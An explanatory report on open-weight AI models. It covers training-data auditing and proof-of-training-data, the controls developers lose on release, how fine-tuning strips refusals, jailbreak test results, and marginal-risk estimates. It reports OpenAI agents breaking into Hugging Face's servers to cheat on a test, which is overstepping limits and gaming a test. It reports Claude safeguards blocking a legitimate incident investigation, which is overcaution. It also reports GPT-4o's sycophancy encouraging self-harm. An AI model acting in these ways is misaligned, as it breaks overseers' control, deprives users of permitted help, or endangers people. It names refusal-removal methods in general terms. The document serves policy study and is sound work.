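Public training data also lets an auditor look for the source of a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all of the model's training data. For the largest OLMo-2 model, that data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

OLMoTrace finds every stretch of a model's answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps those that are long and contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. To search quickly, it uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The longest match for a phrase is therefore next to where the phrase itself would go. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

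In one example, an OLMo model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool showed training documents containing the same words, and users can also find the original web address for most such documents. In another example, the model solved a math competition problem, and the tool found one line of its calculation in the training data, so the model may have recalled part of the solution instead of working it out.

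Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. Many documents may contain the same phrase, and the model could have produced it without any of them. The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up the match, and for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool did far worse than a rival method.

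Training text that matches a model's output may also explain the wording of an answer without explaining the decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision.

Influence functions look for causes more directly, using gradients to estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer. *Test of Time* tried them on 40 scientific papers from OLMo-2's training data, mixed into a random sample of 10,000 documents. When the model answered a fill-in-the-blank question about a paper, the method ranked the right paper first 77.5% of the time and always in the top three. For questions written by another language model, it ranked the right paper first only 17.5% of the time and in the top three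 25% of the time.

A set of 10,000 documents is also tiny compared with the billions in the full training set, and Liu and colleagues say that influence functions take too much compute to run on trillions of tokens. Influence functions are also unlikely to help much with a general tendency, such as a political bias, that may come from thousands of documents at once.

Auditors can investigate such a tendency better with the training code, because they can remove the suspect documents, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. Repeating the training with different random starting points, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest, makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance. This is practical for a model as small as the smallest Olmicro. For a very large model, an auditor would have to experiment on a smaller one and hope that the result carries over. Auditors can also use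 intermediate checkpoints to help decide which data to examine first, which takes less computing than retraining.

### Does the published dataset match the weights?

All of this assumes that the developer trained the model only on the data it published. A dishonest developer could train on other data too and publish only the clean part. An auditor might catch this if the model recited a long passage that is missing from the published data, but failing to find such a passage would prove little.

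*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains an earlier approach to the problem, called proof of learning. The developer gives a verifier a series of checkpoints and a record of which data it used between each pair. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two differ too much, the verifier rejects the proof. The verifier has to allow some difference because the same training run can give slightly different numbers on different machines, and a dishonest developer can try to stay within that margin.

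The record also has to go back to the start of training. Otherwise the developer could train on secret data first and then produce an accurate record of everything it did afterwards.

Checking every step means repeating the whole training run, so a verifier would normally check a sample. If a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has lied about ten, a verifier who repeats 100 segments at random will miss all ten about 35% of the time. Repeating 300 lowers that to about 3%, but takes nearly a third as much compute as the original training. A small amount of secret data is therefore hard to catch this way.

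*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed stronger checks, called "Proof-of-Training-Data". In one, the developer commits before training to a random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A developer who could pick the seed afterwards would have more freedom to make a false record look right.

Their other method uses the fact that a model in training temporarily does better on text it has just seen. If the developer claims to have used certain documents shortly before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should predict them unusually well. A verifier can test this without repeating the training. In experiments, Choi and colleagues' procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on proof of learning, but a developer could still invent a new attack.

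These methods require the developer to hand over checkpoints and data, at least to a verifier. Fully open releases already include them, so anyone with enough computing power could repeat part of an OLMo training run. Closed developers have been less willing to share them. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers typically did not use verification tools, instead making general, unverifiable claims about their data in model cards.

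### What developers disclose, and why they withhold the rest

Some of the newest releases still come with claims of this kind. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the model's training data documentation. It says the company used material from the open internet, public data collections and third parties, some of it in the public domain and some possibly under intellectual-property protection. That description would fit almost any large model, and it gives an auditor no way to answer any of the four questions, although the weights are available to everyone.

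Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to score companies on how much they disclose about their models. Michaelov and colleagues cite it among several works that raised concerns about secrecy, and they say that information became scarcer as models became competing products. Companies' main objection to disclosing training data is probably that rivals could copy data they have spent heavily on choosing and cleaning.

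Copyright is another obstacle, since publishing a dataset means distributing other people's work. Partly for that reason, LAION published only links to images, but the links stopped working over time, so nobody can now check exactly which images went into Stable Diffusion. Publication can also spread personal information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace makes private, copyrighted and toxic material in the training data easier to find. That can also help the people affected, who cannot ask a developer to remove a photo or document unless they know it is there.

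Dangerous text creates the same difficulty as LAION's illegal links. If a developer published its data from before and after filtering out weapons information, anyone could compare the two versions to find the most dangerous documents.

Simple searches are practical even though the training data is large. OLMoTrace runs on a single machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no specialised AI processors. Searching by meaning takes much more computing power. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to prepare their dataset, which included only 1% of the data from the first stage of Olmo 3's training.

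### Options short of publication

The least a developer can publish is a summary of the training data, which EU law already requires of companies that provide general-purpose models. A good summary names the main sources and describes the filters, but an auditor cannot use it to check whether a particular test question or photograph was in the data.

A developer could also keep the data private and let outsiders search it. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a closed company could offer the same service. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used only a search index to check benchmarks against large web collections, and found 27.7% of MMLU's questions contaminated in one of them, DCLM-baseline. An auditor could run the same check on a closed company's index without downloading the data.

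Searching for illegal images could work similarly. LAION found its 2,236 links by comparing lists of fingerprints, and a closed developer could do this with a child-protection organisation and report the number of matches. In both cases, outsiders would have to trust that the developer had included all its data. A text search that displays long extracts would let a determined user piece together copyrighted works, so the developer would need to limit what it shows.

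The most thorough private option is to let an independent inspector examine the training data and code under a confidentiality agreement. The inspector could search for contamination, rerun the data filters and use proof-of-training-data methods to check that the weights were trained on that data, without revealing the data or code to rivals. Other researchers could not repeat the work, so the public would have to rely on the inspector's competence and independence.

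Even the audit of LAION-5B relied partly on this kind of trust. Anyone could download the links, but few people could legally view the linked images, so everyone else had to trust the organisations that confirmed the 1,008 cases.

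## What control is lost once anyone can download a model?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of the control it would keep if it only let an inspector examine the model in private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what changes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, gives a similar account. The two papers are not independent, because several of Casper's co-authors work at the institute.

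| Control | What a host can do | What happens after download |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Whoever runs the model can leave the filters out |
| Trained refusals | Train the model to decline, and keep users away from the weights | The refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them |
| Account checks | Ask who customers are, and ban those who break the rules | Nobody needs an account |
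| Usage monitoring | Look for signs of misuse among all customers | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Updates | Change the model for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | Shut the model down | The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies keep working |

Some of these losses are only partial. Developers sometimes publish filters with the weights, and although anyone can switch the filters off, most people have no reason to. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. It adds that a developer can slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and offer a safer replacement to make the old model obsolete. But other people may put the file back online, as Comfy-Org did with Stable Diffusion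 1.5.

A company that runs the model for other people can bring back account checks and monitoring. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) notes that responsibility for these controls passes to whoever runs the model. Few people own machines large enough for a model like Kimi K3, so many of its users will probably use such a company. But a customer who loses an account at one company can switch to another that offers the same model with fewer rules, or rent machines and run it without supervision.

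When developers cannot monitor a model, everyone else also knows less about how people use it. Anthropic discovered that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. The same misuse of a downloaded model would probably have gone unnoticed. A count of known incidents will therefore tend to make hosted models look worse than open-weight ones, and a lack of reports about an open-weight model is weak evidence that people aren't misusing it.

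### Who gets the repair?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders then found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which removed the faulty update for all users because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues argue that if an auditor found a fault like GPT-4o's in gpt-oss, OpenAI could not reverse the release, though they do not claim it has such a fault. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but users would have to learn about it, download it and check that their own products still worked. Anyone who had fine-tuned the old version would have to fine-tune the new one. Other people may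 have built on those fine-tuned versions. Open-weight models often go through many such stages in different countries, which also makes it harder to decide who is accountable for a fault.

Whether people install a correction depends largely on whom the fault hurts. A company whose coding assistant leaks its passwords will want the new version as soon as possible, but someone using a model to write malware has no reason to replace it with one that refuses. Corrections to safeguards therefore tend to reach the people least likely to misuse the model.

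An auditor who finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards can tell the developer privately, wait for a fix and then publish the details. With an open-weight model, a fix does not change the copies already in use, and the published details may help attackers for as long as those copies exist.

Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, got past the safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6. According to Mindgard, the model gave it bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons. The company told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no answer. Even if Moonshot had responded promptly, it could have fixed only its own service and future downloads, not the copies people already had.

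Central control has disadvantages too. OpenAI delivered the faulty GPT-4o to users through the same kind of update that later removed it, and users depended on OpenAI to agree that it was faulty. With an open-weight model, users can keep a version they trust or fix a problem that the developer doesn't want to fix. For example, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned censored Qwen models to answer more honestly.

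More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, wrote in a public letter in July 2026 that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The companies' argument holds for faults that users want to fix, but it is much weaker for safeguards against the users themselves.

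### How little it takes to remove refusals

Of the six controls, only trained refusals are part of the weights, so they matter most after a release. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could make models comply with dangerous requests they had refused before. Developers have since changed their training methods considerably, but AISI reported in 2025 that the fine-tuning methods meant to suppress harmful abilities could still be undone in minutes with a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues similarly found that the best methods kept failing within dozens of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), though a few experimental safeguards last longer.

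What someone gains by removing a model's refusals depends on the model's knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried to measure this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion.

The researchers measured two things separately. To find out how often a model would help, they put together 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had another AI model judge whether each answer complied. To find out how much it knew, they used a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions on related subjects. They took whichever option the model considered most probable, so a model could not lower its score by refusing. They then multiplied the two results:

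effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly

The "safety gap" is the difference in this number between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards. The researchers removed the safeguards in two separate ways, by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by changing its weights directly, without training.

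Most of the original Llama models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions. With the safeguards removed, the rate went as high as 95%. Scores on the biology knowledge test stayed at about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. Meta's safety training had therefore affected how often the models answered dangerous questions much more than it affected their knowledge of biology.

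The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size because larger models know more. Suppose two models, one at each end of the size range, comply with 95% of requests once their safeguards are removed. The smaller would score 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52, and the larger 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If they complied with only 5% of requests with safeguards in place, both would score below 0.05. Someone who tested only the released versions would see almost no difference between them.

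These scores are a crude guide to danger. A model with no relevant knowledge could get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so if it complied with 95% of requests, it would score about 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also do worse on real dangerous questions than on harmless ones, in which case their method overstates its abilities. They used harmless questions because they knew of no benchmark of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

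Removing safeguards can also damage a model. After fine-tuning, the quality of its answers to trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. The direct change to the weights caused almost no loss, but the researchers couldn't try this method on the 405-billion-weight Llama, which was too large for their eight processors. People who want to misuse the largest models may face the same obstacle until they can rent more hardware or somebody else publishes a modified copy.

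The study covered two model families with ordinary safety training, so the gap may be a different size in other models. One Llama model with 70 billion weights complied far more often than the others before anyone changed it. The finding that refusals leave the underlying knowledge intact matters more than the exact scores, because anyone who removes the refusals can use all of that knowledge.

### Losing safeguards by accident

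People can also remove safeguards without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and Casper and colleagues still list ordinary fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe when released. For example, a company might train a model on its customer-service conversations and not notice that the model has also become more willing to answer questions about poisons.

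Dombrowski and colleagues included sets of 50 and 1,000 training examples with only safe answers in their toolkit, to cover the possibility that a company weakens a model's safeguards unintentionally. They were particularly concerned that the company might then publish its version or offer it as an online service, allowing people with worse intentions to use the weakened model.

The developer's safety tests do not cover a version that someone else has fine-tuned, and neither does an outside audit of the original. Whoever fine-tunes the model would have to repeat the tests, and many small companies probably won't know that they should. Fine-tuning through a hosted service can also make a model less safe by accident, but the host can test the result, keep its filters running and withdraw the customer's version if the tests go badly.

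### Weak safeguards at release: GLM-5.2

Some developers publish models that rarely refuse in the first place. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and both British and American government testers judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber operations at the time. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks that could help with either medicine or weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on it.

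GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. It complied with sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test and more often than the American ones.

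The difference is most likely due to how the requests are worded. GLM-5.2 refuses people who state a criminal purpose but helps those who present the same kind of work as a technical exercise. Attackers can easily present their requests that way, so these refusals offer little protection. Similarly, the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered AISI's cyber tests.

Stricter refusals also hinder defenders, who need help with much of the same work as attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to investigate. The models' safeguards blocked the work, apparently because it resembled an attack, and CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Those models were useful because no outside company could restrict what Hugging Face analysed with them.

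CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service, but left the model's trained refusals intact. The results therefore show how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone. Misuse should be even easier for someone who changes the weights. If Z.ai added strict filters to its own service, they would not affect anyone running a downloaded copy.

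### Documented misuse

The best-documented misuse of modified open-weight models is making child sexual abuse images. Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images. They draw partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for this material online. Their claim agrees with Thorn's findings about Stable Diffusion 1.5.

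Fine-tuning makes the harm worse. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can train models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. Offenders who do this on a private computer avoid the risk of using a hosted service, where they would have to send illegal images to a company that could identify the customer and call the police.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It classified 65% of the 2025 videos as Category A, the most extreme. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* mentions that many more open-source video models became available during the year, which probably contributed to the increase.

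But the foundation says its count depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Videos rose more than 260-fold, while IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) reports that images and videos together rose only 14%, to 8,029. If that total includes all the videos, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. Offenders may have moved from images to videos, or analysts may have searched in different places. The figures show that the material is widespread, but not how many items came from open-weight models or how many would exist without them.

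Evidence about language models is thinner. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for a term used for models modified to remove their refusals. Many of these are probably copies of the same few models in different sizes and formats, and people download them for various reasons, including research and generating fiction that standard models refuse to write. The number shows that modified models are easy to find, but it is weak evidence of how often people use them to cause harm. Casper and colleagues also cite research that found versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks, which is more direct evidence of intent.

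### Hosted models fail too

Defenders of open releases can fairly reply that hosted models also give dangerous answers. Ma (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, tested mostly hosted models and found that worst-case safety rates fell below 6% under hostile prompts. People have also misused Claude for biological work, and some of that misuse got through before the host noticed. If hosted safeguards fail this often, the controls a developer gives up may be worth less than they appear.

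The safeguards on hosted models vary in strength from one company to another. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple attacks on GLM-5.3 succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. However, the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer. A badly guarded hosted model may be easier to misuse today than a carefully trained open-weight one.

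Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments that undid safety training used these services. The host can inspect the training examples, but customers can disguise harmful ones, and nobody has found a reliable way to detect this. A hosted model with a poorly supervised fine-tuning service therefore shares one of the main weaknesses of an open-weight model.

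A company that hosts a model can still respond after its safeguards fail. If it learns of a successful jailbreak, it can block it, add a filter or close the account, and the attacker then has to find another way in. But someone who removes the refusals from downloaded weights has to do it only once, and can then use the result indefinitely and give it to others who lack the skill to do it themselves. The host also has a record of what its customers asked, which may help the police or an auditor work out what happened. These advantages exist only if the host looks for misuse and acts on what it finds.

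A host's controls matter more for some kinds of harm than for others. If a hosted model reveals a dangerous fact, the user still knows it after the host closes their account. But a long cyberattack, or a business that produces thousands of abuse images, requires using the model for days or months, which gives the host many chances to notice and stop it. The developer loses those chances when people run a downloaded copy themselves.

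## How much risk does one more open release add?

Removing a model's safeguards matters only if it lets someone cause harm that they could not have caused as easily before. Marginal risk measures that difference. It is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it, and expected harm over a year is the product of three numbers:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

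An open release could lead more people to attempt harm if help is cheap and nobody is watching. It could also help more of them succeed and increase the damage each success does.

Take ransomware attacks on small companies in one country. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the release | 1,000 | 2% | $500,000 | $10 million |
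| With it, if only attackers use the model | 1,200 | 2.5% | $500,000 | $15 million |
| With it, if defenders use the model too | 1,200 | 2.2% | $500,000 | $13.2 million |

Attackers make 20% more attempts and succeed 25% more often, which raises the harm by 50%, or $5 million. Defenders then use the same model to find and fix flaws in their software, which averts $1.8 million of harm. The marginal risk is therefore $3.2 million a year. If defenders could cut an attack's chance of success below about 1.67%, the marginal risk would be negative, meaning the release would make companies safer overall.

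Testing a model mainly helps estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Even then, it only measures how well the model does on test tasks, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Estimates of how many attacks are attempted and how much damage they do have to come from the police, insurers and victims, who often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### The six steps of a complete assessment

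Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure, which they adapted from computer security. For each kind of misuse, an assessor should:

1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
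4. Give evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with the internet, older tools or closed models.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. A study of scam emails showed that a language model could write personalised messages cheaply, but it hardly examined how well email services already block them. A study of disinformation counted the savings on writing propaganda but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. A study of biological weapons made no comparison with information on the internet, or with closed models whose safeguards had been bypassed.

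The only complete study was Thiel and others' 2023 study of computer-generated child abuse images. Its baseline was that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums it covered. It also gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, and it went through the possible defences one by one.

Kapoor and colleagues say that the incomplete studies may still be right, but do not by themselves show that open models increase the harm. The studies also don't show that the marginal risk is low. Some of the researchers behind the paper worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but it still concludes that open models add considerable risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent. Making such images in Photoshop takes skill, whereas anyone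 can use a model that somebody else has fine-tuned for the purpose, and some image models run on a phone.

The paper judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws. In early 2024 its authors knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded at this with open models, and defenders could use the same tools. Their main assumption, stated as step six requires, was that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools, but events since then have put that in doubt.

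Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### What researchers have learned since 2024

Tse and colleagues complained in late 2026 that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available. One exception is OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which compares gpt-oss with open and closed models that people could already use.

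The evidence has grown most for cyberattacks. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of work by the research organisation Epoch AI. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. This fills part of the gap in evidence that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024, because an open-weight model did a difficult part of an attack cheaply. It does not show that criminals have done the same, or how much the model saved compared with a skilled person or a closed model.

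Much of the other new evidence is about how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. AISI measured it for cyber operations in July 2026, using two kinds of test.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically trained person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest normally require an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

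The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into without help. One range requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which puts it just under seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it came out.

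AISI's overall estimate of the lag was therefore 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier estimate comes from unpublished internal tests and the newer one is based on two models, so the evidence that the lag is shrinking is fairly weak.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although each DeepSeek run would probably get less far. The comparison is fairer on short tasks that both models solved every time, where Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. AISI did not run the open models on their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

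These tests could overstate how dangerous the models are, because the simulated networks had no staff or software responding to attacks, which a well-defended company would have. They could also understate the danger, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, as a determined attacker would.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months in general ability between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured ability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, and counted the days in between. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results,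 and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when the researchers required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
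| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber operations | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber operations | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well but show no clear trend. AISI found the gap narrowing, while Epoch's average for general ability had risen slightly from an earlier figure of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

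Epoch warns that its method may make the lag look too short. Companies with closed models don't always release their best ones, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. CAISI's results fit the second point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 by about 6 percentage points on a public set of programming problems and by 36 on CAISI's own private test, which involves rewriting programs in another language. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so tuning may explain only part of the larger gap on the private test.

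### Why both sides cite the short lag

Supporters of open releases can argue that a model four months behind the frontier adds little risk because more capable models already exist. Opponents can reply that those models have safeguards, and that an open release makes abilities that were new only four months earlier available without safeguards.

The lag between hosted and open models doesn't show how much risk an open release adds, because it measures what models can do, not who can use them for harm. If attackers routinely get around the safeguards on hosted models, they have already had the ability for months, and an open release mainly gives them lower costs and more privacy. If the safeguards usually work, an open release gives many attackers the ability for the first time. Which case applies probably depends on the attacker and the host. Anthropic's researchers found that simple attacks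 failed against its guarded models, but a skilled and patient attacker may do better.

AISI treats the lag between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 opinion essay, applies similar reasoning to the danger of AI systems that act against people's interests. If closed models stay about six months ahead, it argues, their developers have that long to give warning.

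This time helps only if defenders use it to fix their systems. A large bank may do that in weeks, while a hospital with old equipment may need years. Defenders also get no head start on flaws discovered after an open model is released. In Epoch's Firefox study, GLM-5.3 built its exploits from the fixes, so publishing a fix immediately gave attackers with an open-weight model something to work from.

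The same lag can also cover very different amounts of progress. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. When CAISI tested exploit development, Mythos Preview scored 57%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. An open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview could therefore add much more risk than GLM-5.2 did, even if it arrived after the same lag. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models.

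### Which baseline?

The marginal risk of a release depends on what the assessor compares it with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

Suppose expected harm is 100 units a year before ten open releases, and each release raises the current level by 5%. After all ten, expected harm will be 100 × 1.05^10, or about 163 units a year, a 63% rise even though no developer added more than 5%.

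The result for the tenth release varies widely with the baseline. The figures of 158 and 170 below are further invented assumptions:

| What the assessor compares the tenth release with | Harm without it | Harm with it | Apparent increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier open-weight models only | 155 | 163 | 5% |
| All models, with hosted safeguards as effective as they are in practice | 158 | 163 | 3% |
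| All models, as if hosted ones had no safeguards | 170 | 163 | None |
| The situation before the first release | 100 | 163 | 63% |

The first baseline leaves out the people who would have misused a hosted model instead, so it overstates the risk that the tenth release adds. The second includes them and is the most accurate measure of that release's own effect, but it is also the hardest to calculate because it requires knowing how often hosted safeguards fail.

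Using the third baseline is a mistake, but an easy one to make with published test results. CAISI, for example, turned off the filters on several closed models to find out how capable they were. That is the right way to measure ability, but the public, including most attackers, can't use those models without the filters. An assessor who compares an open-weight model with those scores can therefore underestimate the risk its release adds.

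Only a comparison with the fixed date shows the total increase. It doesn't show who is responsible, since nine other developers contributed to the 63%, and it becomes less informative as the world changes. For example, if defenders reduced harm by 5% after each release, the total would end up at about 98, slightly below where it started. A government deciding whether the overall danger is tolerable should use the fixed date, while a developer deciding about one model also needs to know how much that model adds.

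Tse and colleagues suggest reserving the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier. Under that rule, a given ability would get less scrutiny as closed models improved, even if it were no less dangerous. For example, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would qualify for the most intensive evaluation only until closed models surpassed it.

The added risk also depends on what other developers would have done. If a competitor is going to publish an equally capable model in three months, releasing one now may add only three months of extra harm. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and each can use it to justify a release that it would not have had to make if the others had waited.

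The estimate also changes after release. Tse and colleagues point out that people can fine-tune a model later, and they recommend retesting when a developer changes its training data, tools or release method. For copies already in circulation, a new test can at least warn defenders.

### What defenders gain

An open-weight model helped the defender after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events quickly to learn what the intruders had taken, and it turned to GLM-5.2 when Claude's safeguards blocked its investigation. OpenAI later said that its agents had broken in to look for information that would help them cheat on a test.

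According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work out the order of events, list the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the passwords and keys to another company.

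This case contradicts Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools. The attacking agents came from a leading AI company, and the defenders had to use an open-weight model.

It's unclear how much harm GLM-5.2 prevented. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, so the model only helped limit the damage. A fair estimate of its benefit, like a fair estimate of risk, would also compare it with older open-weight models, which might have done the same work more slowly.

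Hosted services could offer part of the benefit by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, but the teams would still have to send confidential data to an outside company. Hugging Face recommends that organisations have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

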